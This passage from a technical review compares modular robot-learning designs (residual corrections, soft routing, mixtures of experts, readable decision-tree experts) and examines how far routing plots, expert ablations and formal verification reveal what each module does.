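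| Base policy, 20 demonstrations | 36 | 28 | 44 | 46 | 70 |
| Base policy, 100 demonstrations | 84 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| HIL-SERL after 10 minutes | 90 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Res-HIL after 10 minutes | 100 | 64 | 50 | 66 | 92 |
| HIL-SERL at the end | 100 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Res-HIL at the end | 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| ResFiT at the end, 100 demonstrations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction helped most with the cable, which the robot had to route around an obstacle before plugging it in. On the peg tasks, the full policy caught up. It was also faster than Res-HIL, taking 2.65 seconds per success on the hard peg task compared with 3.40, and 2.04 seconds on the vent lid compared with 5.98. Learning from scratch let it find quicker movements than those in the demonstrations. But it also learned to push the lid straight through the opening, an unwanted shortcut that caused all of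 its failures on that task.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also report how long the demonstrations took, which allows a rough comparison of human effort. Collecting 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for the peg, 45 for the lid and 60 for the cable. At that rate, going from 20 to 100 demonstrations for the cable would take about 48 minutes, close to the 45 minutes of training with takeovers. With two cameras, the extra demonstrations raised success from 46% to 80%, while takeovers raised it to 88%. Takeovers therefore had an 8-point advantage over more demonstrations, much smaller than their 42-point gain over the original base policy. The operator's work also differed, because the operator mostly watched during training with takeovers.

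Corrections learned without human help can make a policy worse. On the easy peg task, ResFiT started from a base policy with 84% success and reduced it to 4%. It had produced gains on the humanoid, and the study doesn't establish why the results differ so sharply. A version of Res-HIL without its three additions (zero initialization, the penalty before takeovers and copying the operator) also ended below its base policy on every task. Copying the operator mattered most. Without it, success on the easy peg task reached only 20% in 30 minutes.

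Guo and colleagues warned against giving the base action as input to a network that copies the operator's corrections. Res-HIL does this and still succeeds, but it also learns from reward and penalizes large corrections, which may be enough to keep the base policy useful.

### The missing comparison

Few studies compare all four designs on one task, and even fewer count the total experience each design used. The test of ResFiT against a full policy nearly does both for two of the designs, because both had the same demonstrations. Tidd and colleagues estimated training hours for separate policies and an undivided network. McLean and colleagues matched the number of steps for soft routing and plain networks. Neither study tested corrections. In tests by Yang and colleagues, separate policies beat soft modularization but used far more experience in total.

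A complete comparison would count the experience used to train the selector's policies and the demonstrations used to train the correction, and would give the undivided network the same demonstrations and the same total number of steps. It would also cover several tasks, since reusing a frozen policy can only make up for the experience used to train it on later tasks.

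## What the modules reveal about the agent's decisions

People who favor modular agents often argue that they are easier to understand than one large network. This argument claims that a person can see which part acted, say what that part does, and predict the effect of changing it. One of these claims can be true of an agent when the others are false. An engineer may see from a log that policy 3 was running when a robot fell, but not know what that policy does. An engineer who knows that policy 3 is for ice may still be unable to predict how the robot would walk without it.

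| Design | Which part acted | What the part does | What changing it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Clear from a log | Roughly clear if designers trained it for a purpose | Uncertain, because handovers change too |
| Soft routing | All of them, in varying shares | Unclear without experiments | Unclear without experiments |
| Base policy with a correction | Both, with the size of the correction on record | Shifts the base action by a known amount | Clear for one step, uncertain for a whole run |
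| Undivided network | No ready-made parts | Researchers first have to find groups of neurons | Unclear without experiments |

### Logs, weights and corrections

A selector gives the clearest record of an agent's decisions. A log of BAT's choices, for example, would show which of its two controllers ran during each fifth of a second. But each controller is a neural network, so we couldn't tell from the log why the robot put its foot in a particular place. Choices between options that an agent learns from reward alone are even harder to interpret, because those options have no assigned purpose.

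Under soft routing, a module with a large weight can still have little influence. Suppose one module has a weight of 0.8 and outputs 0.05, while another has a weight of 0.2 and outputs 1. They add 0.04 and 0.20 to the mixture, so the module with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. Later layers may then discard part of the mixture. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a test for this in language models. It removes one expert at one token and measures whether the model's prediction changes, then checks whether the expert's routing weight or frequency of use would have predicted the effect.

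*RouterInterp* (2026) instead examines why a top-k router chose an expert. It measures the margin

$$m_i = h_i - \tau_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the score it has to beat to be among the top $k$. It then estimates how much each feature of the input added to the margin. If the margin is 0.1 and one feature contributed 0.3, the router would probably drop the expert without that feature. This explains the router's choice but not what the expert does afterwards.

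A residual policy gives a more direct record of the agent's decisions, because its output is in the same units as the action. Large corrections suggest that the base policy was wrong in those states. But if a correction doesn't affect the reward, training won't shrink it unless the designer penalizes its size, so some corrections may mean nothing. Size is also a poor guide to importance, since a tiny correction can determine whether a plug enters a socket.

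Limiting the size of a correction limits how much it can change behavior in one step, but the changes can accumulate. A correction of at most 1 millimeter per step can move an arm 10 centimeters in 100 steps, and switching the correction off at that point doesn't return the arm to its original path.

Researchers can also find and test modules in a single policy network that has no router. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalizes long-range connections during training, which encourages groups of neurons to form. It detects these groups automatically, then alters their parameters to test how they affect the agent's behavior.

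### Routing plots in soft modularization

The best-known visualization of a router's behavior comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran their four-layer network repeatedly on MT10 with varied goals. They recorded the network's 48 routing weights as one list per sample, then plotted the lists in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar lists near each other.

The samples formed a separate cluster for each task. The clusters for opening and closing a drawer were close together, as were those for opening and closing a window. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent can distinguish the tasks and choose a suitable set of skills for each.

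The plot supports only the first half of that conclusion. The router receives the task's identity as an input, so even an untrained router would tend to give different tasks different weights. t-SNE can also make small differences look like wide gaps. The closeness of similar tasks is more interesting, but the router also receives the state, and two drawer tasks put the arm and the handle in similar positions. The router may therefore give such tasks similar weights because their inputs are similar, rather than because they use a shared skill.

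More importantly, the plot doesn't show what the modules output. In the earlier drawer and window example, if the second module were a copy of the first, both would output 4, and every mixture would also be 4. The routing weights would form the same clusters, but the router's choices would have no effect. Yang and colleagues did not disable any modules to rule this out.

### Components that become copies

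Copying is a real problem. Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Different*, studied diffusion policies that learn from demonstrations and add up several components. Each component $i$ predicts the noise to remove from an action, and a router weights the predictions:

$$\bar\epsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

The training error depends only on the sum of the components, so they can all learn the same prediction. In two sets of simulated tasks, four components became almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 (1 means they point in the same direction). Sokar and colleagues found similar redundancy among experts in Atari agents.

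Laprevotte and colleagues add a penalty for overlap:

$$\lambda \times \text{average over pairs of } (q_i \cdot q_j)^2, \qquad q_i = \frac{|\epsilon_i|}{\|\epsilon_i\|}.$$

Without the absolute values, the penalty could miss components that affect the same parts of the action. For example, predictions of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have an inner product of zero, even though both components affect both parts. With absolute values, their overlap is 1, the maximum. The penalty is zero only if different components predict noise for different parts of the action.

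The table shows results for four components. The *effective rank* is roughly the number of independent directions in their predictions. It ranges from 1 if the components are all copies to 4 if they are all distinct.

| Penalty $\lambda$ (thousandths) | RLBench: similarity | Effective rank | Success (%) | RoboCasa: similarity | Effective rank | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 56.1 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 17.8 |
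| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.63 | 55.3 | 0.25 | 2.57 | 23.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.24 | 3.80 | 53.5 | 0.21 | 3.21 | 21.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.19 | 3.86 | 52.9 | 0.04 | 3.14 | 22.2 |

Separating the components helped on RoboCasa's varied kitchen tasks but not on RLBench's simpler ones. With eight components on a third set of 25 tasks, a moderate penalty raised success from 15.5% to 19.0%, but the strongest lowered it to 8.7%. Laprevotte and colleagues explain that the parts of a robot's action depend on one another, so several components sometimes need to contribute to the same part.

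Distinct components and better performance do not always occur together. On the same 25 tasks, penalties on the router, the hidden activations or the parameters raised success to between 16.9% and 17.9% without making the predictions more distinct. Willi and colleagues assigned last-layer experts to separate games and found no gain in performance.

On RoboCasa, one of the separated components came to control the robot's wheeled base, another controlled the gripper, and two shared the arm. Nobody specified this division. After the separation, the router gave each component a constant weight of 0.25, so its weights no longer contained any information, but the components' outputs revealed their roles.

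These roles are groups of motors rather than skills. Knowing that a component closes the gripper doesn't explain why it does so at a given moment. The penalty encourages this kind of division because it discourages two components from using the same motors, even for different purposes.

### Tying experts to terrain

A designer can instead push the router to use different experts in different situations. *CMoE* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot with five experts that each output a full action. With ordinary soft routing, the weights on the experts hardly changed as the robot moved from hurdles to a slope, stairs and gaps.

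CMoE adds a *contrastive* loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. One small network turns the router's output into probabilities $p^g$ over 32 clusters, and another does the same for a height map of the ground, giving $p^e$. At each of $H$ steps, training reduces

$$L = -\frac{1}{2H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(q^g_t \cdot \log p^e_t + q^e_t \cdot \log p^g_t\big),$$

where $q^g$ and $q^e$ are target cluster assignments for the router's output and the map. The terrain has to predict the router's cluster, and the router's output has to predict the terrain's. A balancing step prevents everything from ending up in one cluster.

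| Success (%) | Slope | Stairs up | Stairs down | Uneven ground | Gaps | Hurdles | Gaps and steps | Bridge and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMoE | 99.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary experts | 95.7 | 79.8 | 90.8 | 98.7 | 81.8 | 97.0 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Undivided network, same size | 96.6 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 100.0 | 22.1 | 77.9 | 27.6 | 38.8 |

CMoE did much better than ordinary experts on gaps and mixed terrain. But the version with ordinary experts also lacked CMoE's terrain encoder, so the contrastive loss may not explain the whole difference. The ordinary experts also beat a single network of the same size on most terrains, even though their routing weights barely changed with the terrain. Experts can evidently help even when a person can't identify their roles from the router.

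With the contrastive loss, the routing weights clustered by terrain. The weights for climbing stairs were close to those for walking uphill and far from those for descending stairs. This clustering is weak evidence of specialization by itself, since the loss trained the router to produce it. Ma and colleagues therefore also removed an expert.

### Disabling and swapping experts

To support a label such as "stair-climbing expert", researchers have to change the expert and check that behavior changes as the label predicts. A convincing test would have four steps:

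1. Before the test, write down which behavior should fail without the expert and which should survive.
2. Remove the expert and rescale the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1.
3. Remove a different expert with a similar weight. If the same behavior fails, the label is too specific.
4. Use the expert where it normally has little influence. A stair-climbing expert should make the robot lift its feet higher on flat ground.

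When researchers remove an expert, they should measure how the robot's action changes in the same state as well as how its success changes over whole runs. In a whole run, the robot soon reaches different states, and the remaining experts may respond to those in new ways.

Ma and colleagues carried out part of this test. Expert 1 was active mainly where the ground rose, so they removed its output and left the other experts unchanged. The robot tried to lift its leg at the stairs but failed and fell, though it could still walk down stairs. This result fits the label, and the descent is a useful control, but they gave no success rates.

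They also don't mention rescaling the remaining weights after removing an expert, which could matter a lot. Suppose every expert outputs 0.8 for the hip joint and Expert 1 has a weight of 0.6 on rising stairs. Removing it without rescaling lowers the total output from 0.8 to 0.32, so the robot may fail to lift its leg even though all the experts are identical. On the way down, where Expert 1 has little weight, removing it would change almost nothing. The same pattern could therefore appear without specialization. Finding the opposite pattern after removing Expert 2, which had more weight on descents, would not settle whether the experts are specialized, but rescaling would.

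*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a more precise effect in a language model. After the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", disabling one expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that the expert mattered for that prediction, but confirming that it has a medical role would require showing that disabling it has less effect on prompts about other subjects.

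Running experts alone can expose labels that are too strong. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts*, trained a robot arm from demonstrations and plotted which of five experts the router preferred. Expert 0 dominated when the gripper moved toward an object or withdrew, and Expert 1 when it aligned objects. These look like separate skills. But when the researchers used a single expert for the whole task, each could still do all three tasks they tried:

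| Success (%) | Expert 0 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | All five, with router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange a cup | 50 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Fold a towel | 50 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Push objects | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

An expert that only moved the gripper back and forth could not reach a 50% success rate at folding a towel. The labels describe where the router tends to use each expert, not everything the expert can do. The experts also share most of the network's layers, which may hold much of the skill. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) uses similar plots of expert use to conclude that its experts capture "meaningful behavioral primitives". That conclusion needs the same kind of check.

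Redundancy also makes a negative result hard to interpret, because if removing an expert changes nothing, that expert may be useless or another may compensate for its loss. *Beyond Parameter Count* (2024) therefore tests groups of experts in Soft MoE. It defines the experts as specialized for an input if a small subset can predict the correct answer with all the others set to zero. When every expert receives a blend of all the tokens, it is unclear what it would mean for one expert to specialize in certain tokens, but this definition still works.

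Swapping modules into a new system is a harder test than removing them. *MeMo*, by Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, divides a robot's controller into a central "boss" network and modules for body parts such as legs. A module can contribute little if it only passes the boss's detailed commands to the motors. To prevent this, *MeMo* adds random noise to the boss's signals during training, which forces the modules to coordinate the motors themselves.

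They then moved the leg and body modules from a six-legged robot to one with twelve legs and trained a new boss. The robot learned about twice as fast as with the best competing method and performed better in the end. If the leg modules had only passed on commands, the new boss would have had to learn the coordination from the start. Laprevotte and colleagues ran a similar test in a simple navigation task. With the right penalty, a component trained in two dimensions solved 97% of one-dimensional problems by itself, compared with 16% without it.

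### Policies that people can read

Another approach makes each expert simple enough to read. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) used decision trees as experts, each of which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. In the version designed for verification, a linear router picks one tree at a time. The system learns to copy a neural network already trained with reinforcement learning.

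Dividing the problem can make the trees much smaller. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent should go left below the diagonal and right above it, a single tree needed 21 nodes. With a router that draws a diagonal line, each of two experts needed only one fixed action. For CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the complete policy is one rule:

$$\text{push right if } 2.18\,x + 7.22\,\dot x + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\dot\theta > -1, \text{ otherwise left,}$$

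where $x$ and $\dot x$ are the cart's position and speed, and $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ are the pole's angle and turning speed. If the cart is still at the center, the pole leans 0.05 to the right and it is turning left at 0.1, the sum is $1.03 - 2.53 = -1.50$, so the policy pushes left. Halving the last coefficient raises the sum to −0.23 and changes the action to a push right. A person can predict the effect of that change without running the agent.

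MoËT lost no reward on CartPole or Pong. On Lunar Lander, its best policy scored over 260, compared with 191 for the network it copied and about 215 for the best single tree. All three tasks have only a few discrete actions. Large trees are also hard to read, and on Pong, single trees kept improving up to a depth of 30.

For robots with continuous actions, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, gave each expert a prototype state $s_i$ and an action $a_i$. The closer the robot is to a prototype, the more that action counts:

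$$\mu(s) = \sum_i \frac{w_i(s)}{1 + \sum_j w_j(s)}\,a_i, \qquad w_i(s) = c_i\,e^{-\tau\|s - s_i\|^2}.$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average action, $c_i$ is a learned weight, and $\tau$ sets how quickly an expert's influence fades with distance. The extra 1 stands for a default action of zero. The experts have 90% of the influence if the $w_j$ add up to 9, but only 9% if they add up to 0.1, a sign that the state is unfamiliar.

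On a simulated one-legged hopper, three experts accounted for the movement: one pushed off, one turned the ankle and one landed. However, with few prototypes, the readable policy scored lower on all seven tasks than neural networks trained by PPO and a related method, TRPO. With the most prototypes, it beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two, but it was harder to inspect. On the two-legged walker, it never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

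Prototypes also had to be states that the robot had visited. When Akrour and colleagues instead let gradients adjust the prototypes freely, scores usually rose once they added a constraint that kept the agent exploring. But some prototypes became impossible poses, with body parts passing through each other, and the researchers could no longer relate the experts to the gait.

*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) uses eight linear experts and a linear router that picks one at each step. Compared with two methods that evolve readable programs, it scored far higher on the walker (4,224 against about 1,090) and on four other robots, but far lower on a swimming robot (45 against about 280). Its apparent lead over Akrour and colleagues' method is less informative, because those scores come from a different simulator with heavier robots. SMoSE's decisions can still be hard to read, since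 each one involves 672 parameters on a four-legged robot. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) uses shorter controllers, each with only a few of the inputs.

Vincze and colleagues train decision trees to copy the router's choices in a form that is easier to read. The trees only approximate the router. Like Akrour and colleagues, they warn that small differences between a policy and its readable copy can grow as the two reach different states. If a copy matches 99% of actions and its errors are independent, it matches every action in a 200-step run only about 13% of the time. The explanation is exact only if the readable policy itself controls the agent.

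### Testing the parts and the whole

Even when people understand each policy, testing the policies separately doesn't show that the combined system works, because switching can create states that neither policy produces alone. Suppose a robot's errors in lean and sideways speed are $(x, y)$. In each step, policy A changes them to $(2y, 0)$ and policy B changes them to $(0, 2x)$. Either policy alone removes any error within two steps, so both pass every separate test, but alternating between them can keep doubling the error.

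Now let the selector alternate between them, starting with B at an error of $(1, 0)$:

$$(1,0) \;\xrightarrow{B}\; (0,2) \;\xrightarrow{A}\; (4,0) \;\xrightarrow{B}\; (0,8) \;\xrightarrow{A}\; (16,0).$$

The error grows without limit, even though neither policy alone would ever produce an error above 2 from the same start. If the selector held each policy for at least two steps, the error would return to zero. Safety here depends on the selector's timing, which no test of A or B can measure. Physical handovers can fail for similar reasons. In work by Tidd and colleagues, policies that were stronger individually almost never completed a course together.

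A test of the whole system has to include the selector and the sequences of policies it can produce. Vasic and colleagues ran such a test on CartPole by translating the router, the trees and the physics into logical formulas. A theorem prover then searched for any starting state in the permitted range from which the pole would tilt too far, and found none. This took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The proof covers only ten steps of a 200-step task and uses a linear approximation of the physics.
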